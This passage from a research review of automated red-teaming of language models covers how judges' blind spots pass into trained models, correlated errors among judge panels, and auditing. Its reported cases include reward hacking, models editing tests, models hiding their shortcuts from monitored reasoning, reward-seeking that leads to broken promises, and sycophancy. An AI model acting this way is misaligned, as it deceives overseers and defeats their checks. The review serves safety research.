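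| Bullwinkel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | each benchmark's own classifier | none reported | XSTest, WildJailbreak | HarmBench attacks on Qwen 19% → 5% |
| Liang and colleagues | reward model, with a language-model judge to select failures | the same kind of judge, with the same prompt | no, only on outputs from before the repair | XSTest | unsafe answers on HarmBench 25% → 5% |

Of the five papers, only *MART* had people label the trained target's answers, so only *MART* could have detected a blind spot that all its automated judges shared. Its safety model started to undercount the target's unsafe answers after training, but it also undercounted ChatGPT's unsafe answers, so this isn't clear evidence that the target inherited the safety model's blind spots.

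The tests by Paulus and colleagues and by Bullwinkel and colleagues could have detected blind spots that the test judges didn't share with the training judges. But neither group reports which kinds of harm remained, and we can't tell from an overall success rate whether a remaining failure came from the judge. For example, DAN jailbreaks still succeeded 24% of the time against Bullwinkel and colleagues' trained target. They suspect that their attacker relied on too few kinds of attack, a problem that even a perfect judge wouldn't have prevented.

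The projects are also hard to rank because they used different test judges. Both ended with a HarmBench attack success rate of 4.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, but the untrained model started at 31.6% in one paper and 18.8% in the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their target answers 94% to 96% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 81% for Paulus and colleagues' target. Most of this gap existed before any training, because the untrained model answered 96% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests and 82% in Paulus and colleagues' tests.

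#### Experience replay with the same judge

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* shows how a system designed to revisit its mistakes can discard the ones its judge missed. The system stores attacks on which the target earned a low reward and replays them, prioritizing those with the lowest rewards or the fewest replays. When the target's reward on an attack rises above a threshold, the system treats the attack as solved and deletes it.

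An attack whose harm the judge misses never enters the store, and the system can also delete a stored attack that still works. Suppose the target first answers with plain instructions and later puts the same instructions in a story that the judge passes. The reward rises, so the system deletes the attack even though the target is still giving the instructions. The paper doesn't report whether this happened. The system also keeps a separate store of requests for which the attacker earned a low reward, so the attacker may return to the same subject, but it will get no reward for eliciting the story again.

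#### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

The best evidence that a judge's weaknesses affect the trained target comes from a comparison by Paulus and colleagues. In one run, they scored each answer separately instead of judging answers in pairs as usual, and the system preferred the higher-scoring answer. They then used GPT-4o to test the targets from both runs.

| How the training judge worked | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
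|---|---|---|---|
| Compared two answers | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Scored each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

Attacks succeeded two to four times as often against the target whose judge had scored answers separately. That target had earned higher validation rewards during training, so it would have looked like the better one to a developer who watched only the rewards. Paulus and colleagues warn that the two sets of rewards aren't directly comparable because they came from different judging methods.

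They take the result as a sign that separate scores are easier to exploit. That is plausible, but separate scores may also be noisier, and random errors slow learning even when the target has nothing to exploit. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the answers that got high training rewards and checking whether they share some feature. The comparison shows that the choice of judging method can leave a target much less safe, but not that the target learned a particular blind spot.

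An experiment outside adversarial training gives more direct evidence. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies of judges and security, cites an experiment in which a changed rubric biased a judge and the bias carried over into preference training. So a bias deliberately introduced through the rubric can pass from the judge into a model. But a blind spot that nobody chose may be much narrower, and the target may seldom produce the outputs that trigger it.

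### Why the target might not inherit them

A judge grades answers, but a target decides whether to refuse based mostly on the request. Suppose the judge catches nine out of ten harmful answers to malware requests and misses the tenth because it is written as a story. Training will teach the target to refuse malware requests, so it will stop writing the stories too, even though the judge never flagged one. In one version of the worked example, this spillover removed half of the disguised harm.

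There is some evidence that refusal works in this general way. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal depends on one direction in a model's internal activity. Developers use this finding to produce "abliterated" models, which have lost most of their tendency to refuse. The attacker in ARES is one of these models. If a single mechanism controls refusal on many subjects, training on the harm that a judge catches could easily affect how the model responds to the harm that the judge misses.

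Trained targets also resist attacks that were not used in training. Paulus and colleagues trained only against readable prompts, yet the success rate of GCG's unreadable strings on Qwen fell from 62% to 25%. The rate for PAIR's readable prompts fell proportionally more, from 45% to 7%, so the protection was weaker against attacks that looked different from the training prompts.

Over-refusal is further evidence of spillover, though an unwelcome kind. Paulus and colleagues' Llama target answered 99% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak before training and 70% afterwards. Spillover could also reduce harm that the judge misses, but Lee and colleagues' results were mixed. As measured by other automated judges, such harm became rarer with graded rewards but more common with 1-or-0 rewards.

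How much refusal helps depends on what the developer trains the target to do. In ARES, a safe answer is a refusal, so training does little to encourage answers that could hide harm. Paulus and colleagues instead train their target to offer safe information on a related subject, which is more useful to an honest user. But the judge then has to decide whether a detailed answer on a sensitive subject is safe, which gives it more opportunities to make mistakes.

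It should also matter whether the blind spot concerns a style or a subject. If a judge misses harmful content written as a story, it still catches plain answers to the same requests, and the target can learn from those to refuse. If a judge doesn't recognize misinformation, as with the moderation tool that had no category for it, the target loses no reward for any answer on that subject. The target could then learn to refuse such requests only by generalizing from other subjects. Blind spots about whole subjects are therefore more likely to remain after training, and a developer can look for them by comparing the judge's categories with the harms the target is supposed to avoid.

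## Can wrong grades change more than the behaviour being graded?

Refusal can spread beyond the answers that a judge flagged, and the effects of undeserved rewards might spread too. If a judge keeps passing harmful stories, the target may learn only that stories earn a reward, and a developer can remove this narrow trick by fixing how the judge grades stories. But the target might instead learn to work out what the judge will accept. Fixing one blind spot would then help little, because the target would exploit another.

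The two lessons can produce identical answers during training, so a developer can tell them apart only by changing something, such as the task or the information the model is given about its grader. None of the safety loops described so far included such a test. The evidence comes mostly from coding tasks and from developers' own models, and some of it doesn't involve grading errors.

### A penalty that silenced the model's reasoning

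Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by taking the shortcut and not writing about it.

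According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% rarer over the run, while the features of solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

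If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. So the penalty probably caused the silence, but this comparison doesn't show whether it also affected how often the model cheated. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model's training, so Argon didn't learn this way.

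Most judges in the safety loops read only the final answer, so they put no direct pressure on the reasoning, but some indirect pressure may remain. In toy experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalizing a model's output for admitting a certain kind of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. A target's reasoning could likewise stop mentioning the harm in its answers, even if the judge never sees that reasoning. That would take away evidence the developer relies on, but it wouldn't mean the target had acquired a new aim.

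### From cheating on code to other misbehavior

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training environments. Models that discovered how to cheat on these tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones, according to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom.

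One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer states in the training prompt that the shortcut is allowed. The model still takes the shortcut and gets the reward, but it is following instructions instead of defying them, so training reinforces less misconduct. If this works, the spread to other behavior depends partly on how the model interprets its use of the shortcut.

The remedy is only partial, and later work suggests that common interventions of this kind can leave the misbehavior hidden until something in the context triggers it. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect outside Anthropic's environments. A reader of their post pointed out that the prompt asking the model to "please hack" gave the highest average rate of misbehavior, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But the rates were low on every test except one,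 and the error bars were fairly wide, so the experiment isn't strong evidence against inoculation.

A coding model that tampers with a test can usually tell that nobody wanted this, but a target that writes a harmful story may not know that the judge misreads stories. If the spread to other behaviour depends on the model recognizing that it is cheating, undeserved rewards in a safety loop should change other behaviour less than they did in the coding tasks. But writing harmful instructions is misconduct even if the target knows nothing about the judge, and rewarding it could directly encourage other misconduct. We can't tell from the coding results which effect would be larger.

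The attacker is a special case because its job is to misbehave. Its misbehavior matters little if the developer never releases it. But in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' self-play, one model plays both roles, so anything it learns as the attacker could affect how it behaves as the target. The instruction to attack may act as a kind of inoculation against this, since it gives the model permission to write harmful prompts. Self-play made the model safer on their jailbreak tests, but those tests might not reveal other kinds of misbehavior.

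### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Misbehavior on unrelated tasks shows that something the model learned has spread beyond the graded behavior, but it doesn't show what. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) directly tests one candidate, *reward-seeking*. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model acts the same as one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developer wants.

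They taught models the grader's preference by fine-tuning them on invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. If the preference were stated in the prompt, capable models might recognize the test and choose whatever the testers seemed to want. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader favors single quotation marks in Python code, while OpenAI's leadership insists on double ones. Python treats the two alike. A second copy of the model was trained on a matching set with the preferences reversed. Each copy was trained on about 9,000 documents, which described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how AI models behaved.

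The measurement is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants single, leadership double}) - R(\text{grader wants double, leadership single})$$

Here $R$ is the share of programs written mostly with single quotes. If $R$ is 70% for the first copy and 30% for the second, the gap is 40 points in the direction the grader favors. Any general tendency to use single quotes cancels out, since both copies share it.

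The two preferences have to conflict. When Højmark and colleagues instilled one preference at a time, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that believes the grader likes single quotes might use them because it assumes users like them too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps nearly always showed correctly whom each version had been trained to please. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its role least well. The method therefore seems more reliable for measuring how a model changes than for establishing whom it ultimately tries to please.

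#### Early and late versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to models from four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so these models differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. For each stage, they trained 36 copies covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties. The fourth party was EU law, included as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

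Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later stages sided more with the grader against each of users, leadership and EU law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Another test used honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke its promise.

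| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents didn't teach the late model to lie, because it already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of them. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though it also believed that leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the late version's behavior again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did.

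One alternative explanation is that later versions absorb the documents better. The small gaps among users, leadership and EU law don't rule this out, because better absorption would mainly enlarge a preference the model already had. The researchers examined this and several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the rise. They acknowledge that the rise comes from a single training run, that most of the tasks were short, and that the fine-tuning could have changed the models in ways they didn't measure.

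All of this can happen even when every grade is right, because the model is still rewarded for following its grader and can learn to do so.

#### Models that had learned to cheat

Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks are more relevant to wrong grades. Test programs decided the reward, and both models learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on simple Python problems. Averaged over the grader's three opponents, the gap in the grader's favor on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned more than how to edit tests.

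The study didn't compare this model with one trained on the same tasks but with tests it couldn't edit. The o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking by itself, so some of the rise might have happened without any undeserved rewards. That comparison would have measured how much the wrong grades added.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on a safety loop by fine-tuning one copy of the trained target to believe that its judge rewards detailed answers while its developer wants refusals, and another copy to believe the reverse. If the target's refusals depended mainly on what it believed the judge rewarded, its good test results might not last once it concluded that nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence of a related problem, in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its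 graders. The targets in most published loops are far smaller than o3 and may be less able to reason about a judge.

### Why varied training might favor the general strategy

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

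Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, which appears in 5% of a model's answers to that task, while reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1% of answers to every task. Both always earn the reward. If the model writes 10,000 answers to one kind of task, the trick earns 500 rewards and reasoning about the grader earns 10. If the 10,000 answers are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick earns only 5 rewards, while reasoning about the grader still earns 10.

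The strategies break even at 50 kinds of task, which is 5% divided by 0.1%. If the general strategy were ten times rarer, they would break even at ten times as many kinds. That relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and *Physics of RL* also reports a roughly straight boundary. The arithmetic covers only the first rewards and relies on the assumption that a reward on one task strengthens the general strategy on all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment supports that assumption on a tiny scale, because widely shared errors outlasted isolated ones.

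Reward-seeking works on every task, but so does doing what the developer intended. With a perfect judge, the two earn the same reward. Random errors don't separate them either, because a model can't predict those errors by reasoning about the judge. Consistent errors favour reward-seeking, because a model that has worked out what the judge accepts can collect rewards that an honest attempt would miss. According to this argument, each blind spot both lets harm through and rewards the model for studying the judge.

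Varying the attacks in adversarial training should weaken narrow tricks, but if the same judge grades every attack, its blind spots stay the same. Refusal is still a simpler general strategy than reward-seeking, and it doesn't require the target to reason about the judge. The target only has to recognize and answer the harmless requests mixed into training, and refuse the rest. Reward-seeking would have an advantage mainly if refusing harmful requests also reduced reward, or if the judge's mistakes were easier to learn than the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

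### Do the newest models still cheat?

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. They note that in June 2026 the evaluator METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By December, at least one measure looked very different. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

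These results show that frequent cheating isn't an inevitable result of current training, though the two tests are too different to measure the improvement between June and December. They are weaker evidence about reward-seeking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about settings where more is. The reverse inference, that a model which rarely cheats has no larger problems, is weaker. Such a model may not be inclined to cheat, or it may have learned that graders now penalize cheating, and it would score well on Gray Swan's test in either case. Distinguishing the two would take an experiment like the one on o3.

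### An update that users liked

Wrong rewards can also come from people. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model markedly *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

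People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so some of these rewards were probably undeserved. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. These behaviours could come from a single disposition to please, or they could be separate habits that earned approval in different conversations. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that would distinguish the two.

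The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing the rollout.

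The trial with users was a weak check for this fault because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. Using the same judge to train a target and to score its final test has the same weakness. The testers could notice the problem because they judged the conversation as a whole, without a fixed measure.

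OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and stored memories of earlier conversations seem to have made sycophancy worse in some cases. We can't tell how much the new reward contributed without versions of the model that each leave out one change.

The update also had no attacker, unlike an attacker-judge loop. At the time, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. An automated attacker with a judge for that kind of harm would probably have missed the problem too, because the damage came from ordinary conversations in which the model agreed too readily.

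OpenAI responded by allowing concerns about behavior to block a release even when the measurements look good, and by giving more weight to hands-on testing. Better tests before release don't always catch problems in time. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its auditing had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It couldn't identify a single root cause, so the case isn't evidence that wrong grades were responsible. Anthropic has since added more tests, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules.

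## Does a second judge or a separate final test catch what the first one missed?

A second judge adds protection only on the outputs that the first one gets wrong. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of harmful outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

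where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' misses on harmful outputs. With a correlation of zero, the second judge catches 80% of the harm that the first one missed. At 0.5 it catches only 40%, although its own miss rate is still 20%.

The benefit also depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. A cautious developer might reward the target only when both judges pass an answer. The target then gets undeserved rewards only for harm that both judges miss, but it loses a deserved reward whenever either judge raises a false alarm. If each judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, at least one of them wrongly flags about 4% when their errors are unrelated and 3% at a correlation of 0.5. The cautious rule for the attacker is to reward it only when both judges flag the answer. Fewer false alarms then earn a reward, but the attacker gets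 nothing for 36% of the real harm it draws out when the errors are unrelated, or 28% at a correlation of 0.5.

### How judges come to miss the same harm

In the worked example, the judge missed 220 harms, 40 plain and 180 disguised. If training removed harm in proportion to the judge's flags, the same 220 remained afterward, so the same calculation applies to a second judge during training and to a different judge in the final test.

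The table compares two invented candidates for that job. Within each kind of harm, their mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harm caught | 95% | 60% |
| Disguised harm caught | 10% | 50% |
| Missed overall, before training | 22% | 42% |
| Correlation with the first judge's misses | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Caught among the 220 harms the first judge missed | 56 | 114 |

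As a second judge, B catches twice as much of the harm that gets past the first judge as A does. An audit before training would still favor A, because A misses about half as much harm as B. A's errors correlate highly with the first judge's entirely because both judges have trouble with the same kind of output.

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, so programmers who work separately can still get the same difficult cases wrong.

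### Nine judges worth about two votes

A panel's value depends on the average correlation between its members. Averaging many unrelated votes cancels much of their random error, while correlated votes cancel less. A formula that Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling converts a panel of $k$ judges into the number of unrelated votes that would cancel as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

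At an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.5, two judges are worth 1.33 votes, and even an enormous panel is worth no more than 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much errors overlap among nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel of nine worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

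The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges with the same error patterns but unrelated mistakes, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The simulated judges' majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong.

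Kohli chose sentences on which people often disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that the models share. But that can't explain all of them, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least four fifths of the people agreed. It was worth 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and each question has a fixed correct choice. The panel's majority vote was right 93% of the time on that benchmark, less often than the best single judge (96%). These tests didn't use outputs from jailbreak attacks, so the figure of two votes may not hold for a safety panel.

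### When all the safety judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* audited four judges on outputs from attacked models. For several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously, yet their verdicts consistently differed from the human labels.

Schwinn and colleagues then checked whether an output that fools three judges also fools the fourth. They left out one judge at a time and selected the outputs that all the others got wrong. If the judges' errors were unrelated, the remaining judge would have been as accurate on these outputs as it was overall, which was slightly better than guessing. Instead, three of the four judges were right on only 17%, 23% and 30% of these outputs.

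The researchers also collected 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right. Judges this inaccurate would often fail together by chance. If each were right 55% of the time and their errors were unrelated, at most one would be right on about 24% of outputs. Assuming the 971 came from the balanced set of 2,746, they make up 35% of it, so shared errors made these joint failures noticeably more common than chance alone would.

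These results combine missed harms with false alarms, so they don't give the rate at which all four judges miss harm. The audit's StrongREJECT filter and broad definition of harm also affect the results. If all four judges apply a narrower definition, some of their shared errors are disagreements with the audit about what counts as harm.

A second judge can still catch most of what the first one missed. In Wan and colleagues' audit, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 harmful outputs and Llama Guard 3 missed 3, so Llama Guard must have caught at least 18 of the 21, however correlated the two judges' errors were. Flagging an output when either judge flags it would have caused at most 26 false alarms among 992 harmless outputs. The second judge probably helped because it drew the line between harmful and harmless differently, especially for misinformation. Neither judge had been used to train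 the two models in that audit, and training against both could make the harmful outputs that both miss more common.

### Why agreement proves little

Researchers often check a judge by comparing its verdicts with another model's, but a high rate of agreement can be a bad sign. Take two judges that are each wrong on 20% of outputs:

| Correlation between errors | Verdicts on which they agree | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
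|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

The pair of judges that agrees most often is also the pair most likely to be wrong when it agrees. Two accurate judges would also agree often, so only reference labels can show whether a pair is accurate or shares the same errors. For example, a second language model agreed with nearly all of the ARES judge's "safe" verdicts. Both models may have been right, or both may have missed the same kinds of harm.

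The same problem limits systems that call a second judge only in doubtful cases. In Lee and colleagues' runs with a second judge, harmful outputs that the first judge confidently passed never reached the second. If people review only the outputs that judges disagree on, they similarly never see a harmful output that every judge passes.

### Judges and the models they resemble

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

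Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A developer who replaces two weak judges with two strong ones may therefore get fewer mistakes, but with a larger share of them made by both judges. Models from different companies can also share errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

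*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, which would affect the correlations.

When one model grades another, it is likely to mark a wrong answer correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges graded 39 models on difficult exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version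 of the questions, 51% against 41%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores than their accuracy could explain.

A target can also come to resemble its judge through training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with two small models, each trained on answers written by a different large model. Both large models then compared the small models' answers. The researchers measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gave its student 60% of wins and the other gave that student 40%, the excess would be 10 points on an average of 50, or 20%.

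| Relation between the judge and the model that supplied the training signal | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Same model, which wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Training answers came from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only chose between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

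The last row is the closest to adversarial training, where the judge grades answers instead of writing them. The bias in that row was much smaller but still present. All the figures in the table come from one pair of students and from tests of general helpfulness. The bias almost vanished with another pair of large models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even when those models had written the training answers.

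The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased wouldn't help. Part of the bias seems to come from style. In a related test, the average excess for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style. In a safety loop, a target trained on examples from a model related to the final judge could therefore score better than it deserves, though these studies didn't test this on harmful outputs.

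### Which differences make errors less alike?

A second judge could differ from the first in its training data, its model family, or the information it sees. It could also be a program instead of a model. Researchers have tested only some of these differences, and none of the results below come from safety judging.

| What differed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording, order of the labels, or more random sampling | Nine judges worth 2.15 to 2.17 votes, against 2.18 | Kohli |
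| Judges reasoned in writing before deciding | Worth 1.94 votes | Kohli |
| Developer | Average correlation 0.39 between developers and 0.44 within one | Kohli |
| Base architecture | Models with a shared one gave the same wrong answer about 8 points more often | Kim and colleagues |
| Rules instead of a language model | Mostly opposite mistakes in mathematics | Gupta and Joshi |

Changing the prompt is easy but barely reduced the correlation between judges' errors. Changing the developer helped slightly on average, though each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Goel and colleagues suggest that even a very different architecture, such as Mamba, may not make a model's errors much less typical.

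Rules look more promising where a program can check the result. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so the two never both accepted a wrong answer. A program might similarly check whether an agent sent an email, whatever the agent wrote about it. But no simple program can tell whether a story contains usable instructions for a weapon, and rules can have blind spots too.

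The effect of training data is harder to isolate because companies seldom disclose their data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as possible reasons for shared errors, but doesn't separate their effects. Giving judges different information is also largely untested as a way to reduce shared errors. It should matter, because a judge given only the answer lacks the attacker's request, and one given only an agent's final message lacks the record of what the agent did.

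### Several evaluators in practice

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming data sets, most of them doctoral students. One participant had noticed that StrongREJECT could give the same prompt different scores. He combined it with keyword matching and an evaluator of his own, assuming that they would even out each other's inconsistencies. Using several evaluators can average out this random variation, but it can't remove an error that they all make.

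Another participant used a machine first, then rules, and finally human reviewers. These checks probably differ from one another more than three language models would, but they can still miss the same harm if each step examines only what the previous one flagged. Eight of the 22 participants said they included some human evaluation, while others stressed that people are hard to recruit and can't read millions of conversations.

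Voting that accounts for how often judges agree might be a cheaper solution. If two of three judges nearly always vote alike, their two votes deserve little more weight than one, and an accurate third judge may be right when it disagrees with them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that methods that ignore this dependence can give wrong labels with high confidence.

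The measured gains are small or inconsistent. Kohli tried one method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, and another that gives accurate judges more weight. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the judges' votes were independent. A third method, which used the correlations between votes, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on another data set.

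*CARE* had better results with a model that separates an answer's quality from features, such as length, that sway several judges at once. According to Gupta and Joshi, it beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two of the empty replies that fool judges. They also note that nobody has tested it, or the methods in Kohli's study, in reinforcement learning. During that training, the target could learn to produce harmful answers that every judge passes, and reweighting a unanimous vote wouldn't normally change the verdict.

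## How can each stage be audited?

When every judge on a panel passes the same harmful output, only a label from outside the panel can reveal the mistake. In safety work, that label usually comes from a person. A training loop produces many thousands of outputs and people can read a few hundred, so the value of an audit depends heavily on which ones they read. Researchers have tried some of the checks below during training, mostly on coding, mathematics or writing tasks. They have tried others only on recorded outputs, and a few are supported only by reasoning, not experiments.

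### The attacker

False alarms are concentrated among the attacks that earned a reward, so an auditor can start there. For each attack, a person reads the goal, prompt and reply, then decides whether the target gave the harmful help the goal asked for. The same person can also run the integrity checks on the attack during this review.

Comparing the judge's false alarm rate in early and late rounds can show whether the attacker is learning to exploit the judge. This rate is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags as harmful. In the worked example, it was 2% both before training (180 of 9,000) and afterwards (196 of 9,780). If it rises while the judge stays the same, the attacker is probably finding prompts whose answers the judge misreads. The share of failed attacks among those selected is a misleading measure because it also grows when real successes become rare, as happened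 in that example.

A falling success rate may also mean either that the target improved or that the attacker got worse. To help tell which, the developer can run the late attacker against a saved copy of the original target. If it succeeds as often as the early attacker did, a weaker attacker probably doesn't explain the fall. If it succeeds less often, the attacker may have got worse, or it may have specialized in the later target, as attackers often do with the model they train against. Both of these checks are supported only by reasoning, and neither can find a kind of attack that the attacker never tried.

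### The judge

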